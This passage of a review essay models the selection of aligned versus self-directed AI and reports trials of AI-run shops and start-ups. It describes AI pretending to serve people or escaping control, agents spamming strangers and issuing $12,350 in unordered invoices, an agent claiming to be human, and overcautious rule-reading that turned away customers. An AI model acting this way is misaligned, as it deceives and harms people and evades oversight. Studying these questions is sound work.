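or the nearest value between 0 and 1. Here p is the chance of a failure in each cycle. People restore an aligned instance with probability s and a self-directed one with probability 1 − s, so s measures how accurately they reward helpful AI. The capacities of AI and of people to restore an instance are h_A and h_H. The term p/c represents the value of the insurance. The formula then subtracts for help that reaches self-directed instances anyway and for repairs that AI can make itself. In the example, p is 0.05, c is 0.1 and both subtractions are zero, so f* is one half.

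### Two thresholds and the required share

Selection eliminates alignment if people too often help the wrong instances or if AI can restore itself too well. In the example, people's accuracy must exceed 74 percent even if AI cannot restore itself at all; 50 percent would mean treating aligned and self-directed instances alike. If people are perfectly accurate, the limit on AI's capacity to restore itself is 53 percent of the human capacity. If failures come once in 50 cycles instead of once in 20, help matters less, and the two thresholds become 86 percent and 20 percent.

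Even when some alignment survives, it may be too little to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity raises the human growth rate and self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. The required share, f_req, is the aligned share below which human numbers eventually shrink as AI becomes abundant. If AI's influence can grow without limit,

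f_req = β₋/(β₊ + β₋),

where β₊ is the benefit of aligned activity to human growth and β₋ is the harm from self-directed activity. If the benefit is twice the harm, f_req is one third. If AI's influence has a ceiling, people's own growth offsets part of the harm and the requirement is lower.

| In the example | For any alignment to survive | For the aligned share to exceed one third |
|---|---|---|
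| Accuracy people need if AI cannot restore itself | Above 74% | Above 87% |
| AI's own restoration capacity, relative to people's, if their accuracy is perfect | Below 53% | Below 18% |

Between the two columns, AI continues to serve people but does not do so enough to offset the harm.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations from ranges they chose for illustration. The aligned share exceeded f_req in only 2.4 percent of them, even though they assumed that AI could not restore itself. The figure rose to 36.4 percent when people also gave instances in normal cycles an extra 20 percent of a normal cycle's output as a reward, and to 99.7 percent when Lo and Zhao chose more favorable ranges for failures, costs, accuracy and the required share. These percentages depend on the chosen ranges and are not estimates of humanity's chances.

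The insurance also works less well if all the instances in a lineage act together, because the lineage can no longer spread its risk. Selection then favors either full alignment or none. In the example with perfect accuracy, AI's own restoration capacity would have to stay below 16 percent of people's, rather than below 53 percent.

### AI that can and cannot restore itself

Lo and Zhao mainly contrast AI that needs people to recover from a shared failure with AI that can recover alone. If AI needs people, and people can help less as their numbers fall, then self-directed AI that harms people leaves fewer of them to restore it. Each failure then destroys more of the AI population, and the harm fades. They prove that the human population cannot dwindle to zero under these conditions, provided AI's influence has an upper limit. In one simulation, 20 percent of AI behavior was aligned, below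 the required 32 percent. The human population declined, the AI population collapsed, people recovered, and then AI began to grow again.

The proof allows the human population to fall to a tiny fraction of one person and then recover, because the model treats populations as continuous quantities. A real population would already be extinct. Gause's predator Didinium depended on its prey, but ate all of it and then starved. AI's complete dependence on people therefore does not ensure that they would survive, though it may ensure that AI would not long outlive them.

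If AI can restore itself well enough to outgrow people without their help, the AI population almost certainly grows without limit, and the fate of people depends on whether the aligned share of AI ever exceeds the threshold f_req. A larger human population can restore more AI, which makes alignment more valuable and helps the human population grow further. A decline in human numbers likewise leads to further decline. If AI starts out scarce, the human population can grow for a while even though the aligned share is too low, but it must become large enough to raise that share before AI becomes abundant enough to reverse human growth.

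Lo and Zhao simulated this race with failures in 10 percent of cycles, a cost of alignment of 20 percent and human accuracy of 98 percent. By their formula, the aligned share reaches the required 32 percent only when people's capacity to restore AI is nearly six times AI's own. In one run, five failures in the first human generation held AI back, and the aligned share passed the requirement in the fourth generation. In another run from the same starting point, the first generation had only one failure, and AI multiplied quickly while human numbers fell toward zero. People won the race within ten human generations in 52 percent of 1,000 random sequences of failures.

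In this setting, chance decides the outcome, as it sometimes did in Park's cultures of flour beetles. Whether or not AI can restore itself, people lack a niche of their own, which is what protects the coffee carts and the cafés. People survive because AI loses something it needs when they disappear, or because its need for their help makes enough of its behavior beneficial to them.

### How the dependence could erode

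Natural selection can undermine the dependence that protects people. If an AI lineage can use resources to repair itself, it switches from serving people to self-repair as soon as self-repair yields more restoration per unit of resources than serving people does. The switch is abrupt, so people might see little warning in the AI's behavior.

Growth alone can have the same effect if a fixed amount of human help has to cover more instances. Suppose AI's own capacity starts at 10 percent of the help people can offer each instance. If the AI population grows tenfold, the help available to each instance falls to a tenth of what it was. AI's own capacity is then 100 percent of that help, far above the 53 percent limit in the earlier example. Human help is now a limiting resource for AI, but its scarcity makes it less worth earning because AI has another way to recover.

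The people who reward helpful AI may also disappear. Checking how an AI system has behaved takes effort, while everyone can share the benefits of better behavior. If the benefits are fully shared, selection favors people who leave the checking to others. Checking can persist if those who do it keep part of the benefit, but only once enough people have adopted it.

Penalties for self-directed behavior work only within limits. In one example, an AI instance loses 10 percent of its growth by serving people, 15 percent by pretending to serve them and 20 percent by escaping their control, while inspectors misjudge one instance in ten. Selection favors genuine service only if the penalty takes between about 12 and 56 percent of an instance's growth. If the penalty is smaller, self-directed instances still grow faster despite it, and if it is larger, pretenders grow faster because inspectors sometimes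 punish honest instances by mistake.

People may also stop maintaining the ability to manage without AI, which would weaken their control over it, much as Kulveit and colleagues fear. In a separate calculation, Lo and Zhao find that selection favors a share of independent people equal to the chance of an AI failure in each human generation divided by the fraction by which independence reduces a person's reproduction. If the chance is 3 percent and the reduction is 30 percent, only a tenth of people remain independent, and that share shrinks as AI becomes more reliable.

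Selection may take a long time to produce these outcomes. Most of Lo and Zhao's results assume that AI behavior adjusts immediately to current conditions. When they simulated the adjustment in three cases, the median time to get close to the favored share ranged from 600 to 2,200 AI generations, or 12 to 45 human generations. AI developers could change their models' behavior many times before then.

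### Mutualism under governance

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence*, by Somyajit Chakraborty, adds institutions to the relationship. It scores each person and AI system on physical viability, trust and social legitimacy, rather than counting people or machines. Each AI system also has a score for its freedom to develop. Mutual benefit lets one side's score raise the other's, while self-limitation, governance and penalties for conflict hold the scores back.

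A simplified version with one score for people, H, and one for AI, A, shows when such a system is stable. Suppose the scores change at the rates

1 − qH + wA for people, and

1 − qA + wH for AI,

where w is the strength of mutual benefit and q is the strength of restraint. If q is 1 and w is 0.5, both scores settle at 2, twice what either side would reach alone. If w exceeds q, each increase produces a larger one, and the scores climb until something else stops them. Chakraborty's general condition is that the weakest restraint in the system must exceed the strongest mutual reinforcement. The system then has a single resting point, which it approaches from any start.

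More governance makes this condition easier to meet, but it also lowers both scores. In the example, doubling q to 2 lowers them from 2 to 0.67. The condition guarantees only that the system reaches an equilibrium. Chakraborty defines that equilibrium as coexistence, so a stable outcome could still be poor for people.

His simulations illustrate both problems. An index of coexistence reached 0.991 with moderate governance. Without governance, AI came to dominate and the index fell to 0.320. Too much governance suppressed AI's development and its benefits, and the index fell to 0.352. He also ran the model from 1,225 combinations of initial AI development and governance. Of these, 52.5 percent led to coexistence, 40.5 percent to AI domination and 7.0 percent to a lasting state with little benefit. The initial level of AI development mattered most. A system with a single resting point could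 not end up in three different states, so these runs fall outside the conditions of the stability theorem. The 52.5 percent is close to Lo and Zhao's 52 percent only by coincidence, since the first is a share of points on a grid and the second is a share of random histories.

### When AI replaces skill

People can also hand work to AI gradually by copying colleagues who do so. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) compares people who use no AI, complement users who ask AI for suggestions but do most of the work themselves, and substitute users who let AI do most of it.

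In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person available. Most fall short, but the results vary, and occasionally someone surpasses that person and becomes a better example for the next generation. Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both the average shortfall and the variation, and that using AI as a substitute reduces both by more.

In one setting, the typical shortfall without AI is 1 unit of skill and the spread is 0.5. Complement use cuts the shortfall by 20 percent and the spread by 5 percent, while substitute use cuts both by half. The paper's equations imply the following results for a population of 1,000:

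| Use of AI | Average skill compared with the person copied | Gain per generation if everyone uses AI this way |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.71 | 2.74 |
| Complement | −0.53 | 2.76 |
| Substitute | −0.36 | 1.37 |

In a mixed population, everyone copies the same best person, so everyone benefits from the variety that complement users maintain, but only complement users bear the burden of maintaining it. Substitute users are therefore ahead on average, and others imitate their methods. Substitute use spreads through a population of complement users and takes over, even though a population made up entirely of substitute users improves only half as fast.

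Selection between groups can reverse this result if people learn mostly within their own group. In one simulation, Zhong and colleagues divided 1,000 people into three groups, with 85 percent of contacts within groups. Complement use spread to all three, but substitute use won when anyone could learn from anyone. In a larger set of runs, complement use prevailed only when more than about 90 percent of learning was within groups. The advantage of complement use is slower to appear, taking 18 generations in one comparison, and separating the groups gives it that time.

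Strong boundaries are not enough if substitute use is also better for the group. Complement use has the long-run advantage only if

(extra loss of spread)/(extra gain in accuracy) > α/[β(0.577 + ln N)],

where α is the shortfall without AI, β is the spread and N is the population. In the example, the left side is 1.5 and the right side is 0.27. A larger population makes the inequality easier to satisfy, because it has more chances to produce an exceptional learner, although the paper's own commentary draws the opposite conclusion.

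Zhong and colleagues recommend preserving boundaries between organizations. A firm whose staff use AI as a complement might eventually outperform one that lets AI do the work, provided its rivals cannot quickly copy its best ideas. But firms hire each other's staff and buy the same AI models, so the requirement that 90 percent of learning stay inside the firm looks hard to meet. The result also depends on AI continuing to reduce variety. They acknowledge that later systems might restore variety, and that people using AI might go through generations of learning more quickly.

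### Creators and the AI trained on their work

Yao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition*, model a market in which AI needs its competitors' work. Human creators compete for users' attention, which each attracts in proportion to the amount and quality of what they produce. AI output grows with the human work available for training:

AI output = k × (human output)ᵇ,

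where k and b describe how well the AI system learns and b is between 0 and 1. With invented values of k = 10 and b = 0.5 and a fixed 1,000 units of attention, the results are:

| Human output | AI output | Human share of attention | Attention per unit of human output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 200 | 67% | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50% | 5 |
| 25 | 50 | 33% | 13.3 |
| 1 | 10 | 9% | 90.9 |

As human output shrinks, AI output shrinks too, and each remaining human work attracts more attention. If AI output had stayed at 100, one unit of human work would have attracted 9.9 units of attention instead of 90.9. AI's dependence on human work therefore gives human creators an advantage when they are rare, although their share of the market still falls.

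Yao and colleagues prove that the market has a single equilibrium when AI is a separate competitor and its output grows with human work at least as fast as attention does. In a large market, human output still grows with the audience and with creators' efficiency, and AI changes the total by at most a constant factor. They call this symbiosis, but in the simulations total human output and earnings fall as AI improves. Because AI depends on human creators and benefits from them while harming them, ecologists would probably call the relationship something closer to parasitism.

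The model predicts more conflict when every creator can use AI. With several topics, there may be no stable outcome. In one constructed case, creator A switches to AI, and creator B responds to the tougher competition by producing less. A's AI then has less to learn from, so A returns to human work and B adopts AI. This cycle continues indefinitely. Few models have producers converting in both directions.

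With a single topic, a stable outcome exists under mild conditions, and the least efficient human creators switch to AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, nearly all of them switch. The few who don't switch can do well, and in the simulations their average earnings rose as AI improved. In other simulations, where AI was a separate competitor, stronger AI also pushed human creators from popular topics toward niche ones, so dependence and resource partitioning occurred together.

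All of this depends on AI needing new human work, since a system already trained on a century of novels keeps what it learned when novelists stop writing. *Content Creation with Spillovers* (2026) argues that AI-generated data cannot replace human work, citing evidence that models trained on such data get worse. The argument is weaker in mathematics and programming, where computers can check AI systems' answers and developers can train the systems on the correct ones.

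AI's need for human work might also keep creators in a market as data suppliers after they lose their customers. *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators, one better than the other, alongside AI output trained on both. If the platform pays nothing for training data, it prices the creators' work so that the weaker creator still makes enough sales to stay, because it would lose her data if she left. If it has to pay for data, that income is enough to keep her. The platform then raises the price of human work and she loses all her customers, although AI's quality and price are the same in both cases. She now only supplies data to the AI that replaced her, but both creators earn more than they would without data payments.

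AI developers do not necessarily pay more for what is rare, either. *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) finds that a dominant AI firm underpays all creators for training data and reduces the incentives of the most original ones most, because it prefers representative data. The paper also describes a longer-term problem in which people rely on a good AI model, their work becomes more alike, and later versions trained on that work get worse. The loss of original work would hurt the AI firm, but the market would not reward creators for preventing it.

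### Shared resources, rarity and dependence

The models reach different conclusions partly because they include different kinds of interaction:

| Model | Shared limiting resource | Whether being rare helps | What AI needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and Zhao | None between people and AI | Only if a shortage of people weakens AI | Restoration after failures |
| *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* | None stated explicitly | Not modeled | Data, energy, maintenance and permission |
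| Zhong and colleagues | None; methods spread by imitation | No, rare complement users lose ground in a mixed population | Not modeled |
| Yao and colleagues | Users' attention | Yes, if AI output falls with human output | Human work to learn from |

Of these models, only the contest between creators combines dependence with competition for a limiting resource. Lo and Zhao's equations include no resource, such as land or electricity, that both people and AI need. The human population in their model could therefore grow alongside a benevolent AI population, whereas in a model like Korinek's the same AI population would outbid people for farmland. Because Lo and Zhao's model leaves out scarcity, its favorable result does not show that mutualism can overcome competition.

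The usual test for coexistence is whether each population can grow when rare while the other is established. This test is hard to apply when AI depends completely on people, because AI could not remain established without them. The relevant questions are instead whether people recover after their numbers fall and how low those numbers get first.

### From people and AI models to organizations

Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they leave out selection through the organizations that develop and deploy AI. Their argument about shared failures could apply to AI-run firms that use the same model, since one faulty update might stop all of them. But like comparative advantage, AI-run firms' dependence on people might keep people in work without keeping human-run firms open, because an AI-run firm could employ its own technicians. This dependence would protect human-run firms only if AI-run firms needed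 something that only human-run organizations could provide.

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection favors full alignment when the rewards people give in normal times cover its cost. Customers already reward firms for good service by paying them. An AI-run restaurant could be fully aligned with its diners and still take all the business of the human-run restaurant next door by serving them well.

The problem of shared benefits applies more directly to organizations. Suppose human-run repair companies agreed to repair systems only for AI-run firms that bought from human-run suppliers. Any one company could earn more by repairing everyone's systems, while the others lost income by refusing customers. The agreement would need enforcement, such as a contract or a law.

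The contest model fits organizations best, because a creator can be a small business, such as a newspaper or a recording studio, that both competes with AI and supplies its training data. The model applies much less well to restaurants or laundries, because AI may not need to learn from their daily work. Even in publishing, an AI developer could buy what it needs from individual writers without keeping any human-run publisher in business.

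Some of the quantities in these models could be measured. Researchers could use outage records to see how often a shared fault stops many AI-run firms at once, although Lo and Zhao know of no recorded failure that meets their definition, which requires it to eliminate every instance that nobody restores. Researchers could estimate AI's capacity to restore itself by simulating the same outage at several AI-run shops, allowing human help at only some of them, and comparing how many resume business. The required share would be much harder to estimate because it depends on how AI behavior affects the growth of the whole human population. For organizations, it would be more practical to measure how AI behavior affects the market share of human-run firms.

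Developers could test the contest model by training similar AI systems with and without recent human work and comparing the results. Researchers could test Zhong and colleagues' assumptions about skill by randomly assigning workers to use AI as a complement or a substitute, then measuring their average performance and its variation over several rounds of learning. Chakraborty's scores for trust and legitimacy would first need definitions precise enough for two researchers to give the same firm the same score.

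## Observations of AI-run businesses and automated traders

Computer programs have competed with human traders on a large scale since the 1980s, but people still ran the firms that owned the programs. AI systems have run shops only since 2025. They make most of the everyday decisions, although the owners supply the money and sometimes step in.

### Trading strategies as species

In *An ecological perspective on the future of computer trading*, a review for the British government, Farmer and Skouras (2011) treat each trading strategy as a species. Its population is the capital traders put into it, and its food is inefficiency, meaning any pattern that makes prices predictable enough to profit from. They expected many species because the programs of the time followed fixed rules, so each could do only one narrow task well.

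To describe how strategies affect each other, they use a quantity called the gain,

g_AB = ∂r_A/∂x_B,

which is the change in strategy A's return, r_A, for each additional unit of capital, x_B, in strategy B. Two strategies compete if each lowers the other's return, and they are symbiotic if each raises it. If more capital in B raises A's return while more capital in A lowers B's, then A preys on B.

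The main example is pairs trading. Mutual funds try to keep a fixed proportion of their money in each stock, so they sell stocks that have risen and buy stocks that have fallen. These trades push prices partway back. When two stocks that normally move together diverge, a pairs trader buys the one that fell and bets against the one that rose, before the funds trade in the same direction. The more the funds trade, the more the pairs trader can profit, but pairs trading worsens the prices the funds get. In ecological terms, pairs traders prey on the funds and compete with each other.

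Returns fall as more capital pursues the same trades. If these price reversals yield a total of $100 million a year however many traders pursue them, $1 billion of capital earns 10 percent and $5 billion earns 2 percent. A firm that needs 5 percent to pay its staff has to leave before one that needs only 1 percent to run its programs, just as the species with the lower R* eliminates its competitor.

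Prediction Company, a trading firm, tested a pairs-trading model on about 1,000 stocks using data from 1975 to 1998. The correlation between the model's predictions and price movements two weeks ahead fell from about 15 percent to 5 percent over that period. More funds crowding into the strategy could explain the decline, but only a handful used this family of strategies in 1990, so something else may explain the earlier part. Regulation could also create a niche. A change in disclosure rules made a second strategy possible in the 1980s, and the correlation between its predictions and price movements grew to about 5 percent over the following decade.

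The decline in pairs trading was slow partly because investors need years of data to tell a real pattern from luck. A strategy's Sharpe ratio, S, is its average yearly return divided by the standard deviation of that return. After t years, the average return is S√t standard errors above zero, so reaching the usual threshold of two takes 4/S² years. A live trial to convince other investors takes just as long. For a typical successful strategy, with S equal to 1, the total is eight years.

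In August 2007, several large firms that needed cash during the subprime mortgage crisis told their pairs-trading groups to sell their holdings. Thousands of funds held similar positions, so these sales caused losses at other funds, which then sold too, and many of them closed. According to anecdotal evidence that Farmer and Skouras cite, the survivors made enormous profits soon afterward. This looks like growth when rare, since fewer funds were left to share the opportunities, although some of the profit may have come from prices returning to normal. The funds that recovered used computers heavily, so the episode is weak evidence about whether human traders could recover after becoming rare.

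### Where programs replaced human traders

Traders had known about pairs trading since the 1920s, but it required too much information to do by hand on a large scale. It spread once computers could do the work. Programs also took over much of market making, which is constantly offering to buy and sell a stock and earning the difference between the two prices. Exchanges had once appointed people to do this, but when they switched to electronic order books, anyone could compete for the business, including traders with automated systems.

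Speed made it hard for human market makers to return. The New York Stock Exchange took 5 to 10 seconds to execute a trade in the 1980s and microseconds by 2011. A lone human market maker among fast programs would gain no advantage from being rare, because the programs could trade against his outdated prices before he changed them. IBM forecast in 2006 that automation would eliminate 90 percent of trading jobs.

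People still owned the capital, managed portfolios and spent years refining the programs, which could not adapt to situations their programmers had not foreseen. Trading firms remained human-run even if no person placed a trade. Firms in these markets mostly automated particular tasks, which is poor evidence that AI-run firms can eliminate human-run ones. It does show that people can lose an entire line of work within an industry while continuing to control its firms.

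Farmer and Skouras could not measure how much trading people still did, because most countries did not record which strategy had placed each order. In *What have we learnt about financial ecology, market speed & auctions?*, a talk at the London School of Economics, Skouras (2023) concluded that researchers were still at an early stage of identifying the species and their interactions, but he thought a revolution in financial ecology might be close. He saw some hope in other researchers' work on similar questions about "clienteles", their term for groups such as retail investors, mutual funds and high-frequency traders. In one such study, he and two colleagues found that retail investors' trading moves prices away from the underlying value of companies.

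The two researchers had also proposed replacing continuous trading with auctions held about once a second at slightly random times. A trader a millisecond faster than rivals would then gain little. In Chesson's terms, such auctions are an equalizing mechanism. By 2023 the London Stock Exchange and its competitor CBOE had introduced frequent auctions, but these handled only a few percent of European stock trading. Continuous trading carried on alongside them, so fast traders could avoid the auctions, and Skouras believed that keeping both defeated the purpose.

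In 2011, Farmer and Skouras explained the variety of trading species by the narrowness of each program. They thought that flexible artificial intelligence was a long way off, a premise that is now outdated. An AI agent that can research stocks, write its own trading programs and respond to news is much less narrow, and may leave fewer gaps for other traders, human or automated.

### Project Vend

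In Project Vend, the AI company Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Claudius lost money in the first phase of the experiment. Employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, and it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer.

For the second phase, Claudius received a newer model, a customer database and better tools for managing stock and payments. The project also expanded to San Francisco, New York and London. Revenue rose and weekly losses largely disappeared, but Anthropic still found the agent worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and imposters. Wall Street Journal reporters exploited a similar weakness in another AI-run vending machine, bankrupting it by manipulating it into giving away its entire stock.

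The model and the tools changed at the same time, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. The shop also served employees of the company that made the model, and it did not have to outbid another tenant for space. Without a human shopkeeper serving the same people on the same terms, even a profitable week would not show whether the AI system had any competitive advantage.

### Andon Market

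Andon Market is a San Francisco store that sells to ordinary shoppers and is run by an AI agent named Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease for the store, which opened in April 2026, and gave Luna $100,000, a company card and instructions to make a profit. Luna chose the brand, stock, prices and opening hours, and hired the staff. Human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

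The store has made sales but no profit. An early report, Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, put spending on running it at about $13,000. By September, the original $100,000 had fallen to $60,000, according to an SFGate reporter quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). He found that revenue was far below the cost of running the AI system. If the fund shrank evenly over five months, it lost $8,000 a month and at that rate would run out around the following spring, two years before the lease ends. Some of the $40,000 probably went on opening the store, though, so the monthly loss may now be smaller.

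Luna's mistakes added to the costs. It ordered 1,000 toilet seat covers for the staff bathroom and put the other 999 on sale. Customers had to order from Luna by telephone, even when a clerk was standing beside them. In June, two visitors couldn't buy anything because Luna was offline and the clerk had no authority to take payment. They ordered mugs by email instead, and the mugs arrived broken about two weeks later.

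Luna also relied on people for some of its management. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna gave warnings and arranged training for months but took no stronger action. It had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up the policy and reconsider whether the employee was a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Petersson, the Andon Labs co-founder, said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

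Felix, a clerk at Andon Market, told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store", with an AI system, Luna, that kept a checklist. He considered Luna a decent manager, but when it asked him to check something in the back, he sometimes ignored the request and watched the sales floor instead. The Next Web notes that every major decision so far had followed a prompt from a person. Andon Market is therefore only partly AI-run, and its losses and any future profits could not be attributed entirely to Luna.

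Andon Labs can keep the store open for reasons unrelated to retail profit. It studies how AI agents fail, and says it never expected Luna to make money. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except as marketing for the company. Guaranteed pay also protects the staff from the store's losses, and Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, reports that they are content despite them. A human-run gift shop with the same sales would not have this backing unless its owner was unusually willing to tolerate losses.

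Publicity also makes it hard to tell whom the store competes with. Someone who buys a candle there may have skipped another gift shop on the street or may have come only to see the AI. This curiosity gives AI-run shops an advantage while they are rare, but the advantage would fade if every street had one. Early reports on Andon Labs' café in Stockholm need the same caution. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) appeared after about two weeks of trading, when the café's novelty would have been greatest.

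### AI agents that start their own businesses

In two recent tests, AI agents had to invent businesses as well as run them. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports on seven models that each had 72 hours, $300, a computer, a bank account, an email address and instructions to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. They spent about $360 of their combined $2,100, and running the models cost roughly another $2,800.

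Finding customers was the main obstacle. The seven businesses attracted a total of 11 genuine visitors. The agents sent 2,797 emails, many of them unsolicited. An agent using the model Grok 4.5 collected addresses from a forum for job seekers and advertised a résumé service to them so persistently that one recipient complained publicly. Another, using Qwen 3.8, reached its email limit and began sending invoices instead, billing strangers $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs and voided the invoices. Most of the other agents were idle much of the time, including one that put itself to sleep for more than 40 hours in a row.

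A larger test followed about three months later. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI agents started 15 businesses, and all of them lost money. According to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), three models each launched five businesses on November 30, with $1,000 per business. The agents could advertise but could not contact strangers directly, and they had to offer something a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

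| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses exclude the cost of running the models. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least because it was the least active. It spent an average of $65 per business on advertising and turned away paying customers because it interpreted the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Ranking the models by profit over three days therefore favored an agent that barely traded, although a business cannot last without sales.

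Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to running a viable business. Its five businesses took in about 41 cents for every dollar they spent, mainly from energy reports for builders and programs for funerals. Only 1.7 percent of people who clicked on its advertisements bought something, compared with about 4 percent for a typical human-run business. At the human rate, the same clicks would have brought in roughly $1,640, still less than the $1,710 in costs, even before counting the cost of the model and of filling the extra orders.

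All 12 sales came through Google Ads, so these businesses shared a limiting resource with human-run firms, the attention of people searching for the same things. Thousands of AI agents bidding for it could raise the price of advertising for human-run firms, even while losing money themselves, as long as somebody kept funding them. Fifteen agents spending a few hundred dollars each were far too few to have that effect.

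### Skyfall AI and the purchase of human-run companies

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, buys existing companies, so it doesn't have to find a first customer. PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026) described its plan in July. Skyfall would spend up to $1 million on a small software or online retail business, give an AI system control of pricing, marketing, support, finance and operations, and try to double revenue in six months. People would keep only legal and regulatory duties, such as filing taxes.

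By November, Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge of their daily work. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that monthly revenue at the first had risen by 127.7 percent. Revenue at the second was still 3 percent below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge.

The first result is the best any of these AI-run businesses has reported, but it is for revenue, not profit. An agent can raise revenue by spending more on advertising than the new customers are worth. Skyfall AI says the growth took place over the last quarter, but Steve had run the business for only "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. At the second business, Skyfall says revenue has stabilized after five years of decline. But a business shrinking by 17 percent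 a year would also lose 3 percent in two months. Without knowing how fast revenue had been falling, an outsider can't tell whether Steve made any difference.

People also kept more control than the July plan suggested. A human owner sets Steve's goals and makes the most important decisions. Software checks each proposed action against the owner's rules, then allows it, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, Steve might issue refunds of up to $30 on its own but need approval for larger ones. Depending on which decisions the owner reserves, these companies could count as human-run firms with heavily automated operations.

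Skyfall's purchases are nonetheless a clear example of companies moving from human-run toward AI-run. The startup looked for companies run by their owners or a few workers, and it plans to spend another $2 million on five more. It could keep buying companies with investors' money even if Steve ran them no better than their previous owners.

In late 2025, Skyfall published a simulation of an amusement park business in which human players did several times better than agents based on the leading language models. The simulation compared people and agents directly on equal terms, which none of the tests with real businesses has done, but the models have improved considerably since then.

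### Resources, rarity and outside money

The cases differ in whether human-run and AI-run producers needed the same things and in who paid for the AI side:

| Case | Shared limiting resource | Human-run side when rare | Outside money for the AI side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | Yes, the same price patterns | Recovery not measured | Not needed where trading was profitable |
| Project Vend | Employees' spending, with little direct competition | Never rare | Yes |
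| Andon Market | Shoppers' spending and retail space | Never rare | Yes, including guaranteed wages |
| Bottleneck Labs' test | Potential customers, but almost none visited | Never rare | Yes |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Buyers and advertising space | Never rare | Yes |
| Skyfall AI | Probably software customers | Never rare | Yes, to buy the companies |

In every case since 2025, the AI-run businesses were the rare newcomers. These trials therefore test at most half of the growth-when-rare condition, which is whether AI-run firms can increase in a market that human-run firms dominate. So far, the evidence that they can do so without outside money is weak. The trials don't test whether a few human-run firms could return to a market full of established AI-run ones, because no researcher has found such a market.

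Investors who replace lost capital sustain AI-run businesses much as Gause sustained his predators and prey by regularly adding more of both. To find out whether AI-run shops can increase in number without outside money, a researcher would have to charge a shop for rent, wages and computing, then see whether its profits could pay for a second one.

### Why short trials settle so little

Three days is far too short to observe exclusion. Suppose AI-run firms hold 1 percent of a market, and the ratio of their sales to those of human-run firms grows by 20 percent a year. They would need about 25 years to reach half of the market and 50 years to reach 99 percent. Over a 77-hour trial, their share would rise only to 1.0016 percent. Early growth would also look much the same if AI-run firms eventually leveled off at 30 percent and coexisted with human-run ones.

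Short trials also make it hard to tell skill from luck. By Farmer and Skouras's formula, 72 hours of results would be convincing evidence of a real profit only if the strategy had a Sharpe ratio of about 22. A typical successful investment strategy has a ratio of about 1. Shops do not earn returns in the same way as traders, but a few days' sales are at least as easy to misread, because one large order can make a bad business look good.

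Failures are also weak evidence, as Badali and Zilman's result for lone invaders implies. If each of the 22 businesses in the two start-up tests had a one-in-ten chance of lasting success, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of all 22 failing. That chance is probably higher in reality, because businesses run by the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Human-run businesses often lose money at first too, so a fair test would give people the same budgets, rules and deadlines.

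Waiting longer creates a different problem, because the competitors change. Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in August, while the agents in the November test used newer and stronger models. A three-year trial of one fixed system would produce results about an AI manager that nobody still used. The price of AI is also falling quickly, so a store whose main expense is computing could move from loss to profit without selling more.

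An online marketplace would be a better place to study exclusion and recovery, because it has many sellers and records every sale. Suppose a site for illustrations admitted AI-made work in half of its categories, chosen at random, and delayed it in the rest. Researchers could compare how many human sellers joined, left and earned enough to stay in each half. They would also have to record whether a person or an AI ran each business, because a person selling AI-made pictures still counts as a human-run business.

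A fall in the number of human sellers would show competition but not necessarily exclusion, because their numbers might level off once the remaining ones served customers who wanted human work. To test whether their numbers can recover, researchers could wait until human sellers were scarce in some categories, then pay a random group of new ones to open shops there and stop paying after a few months. If those shops covered their costs and others opened without payment, human sellers could increase in number when rare. If the shops closed once the payments ended and unpaid newcomers also failed, the few human sellers still on the site would probably be there only because beginners kept replacing those who left.
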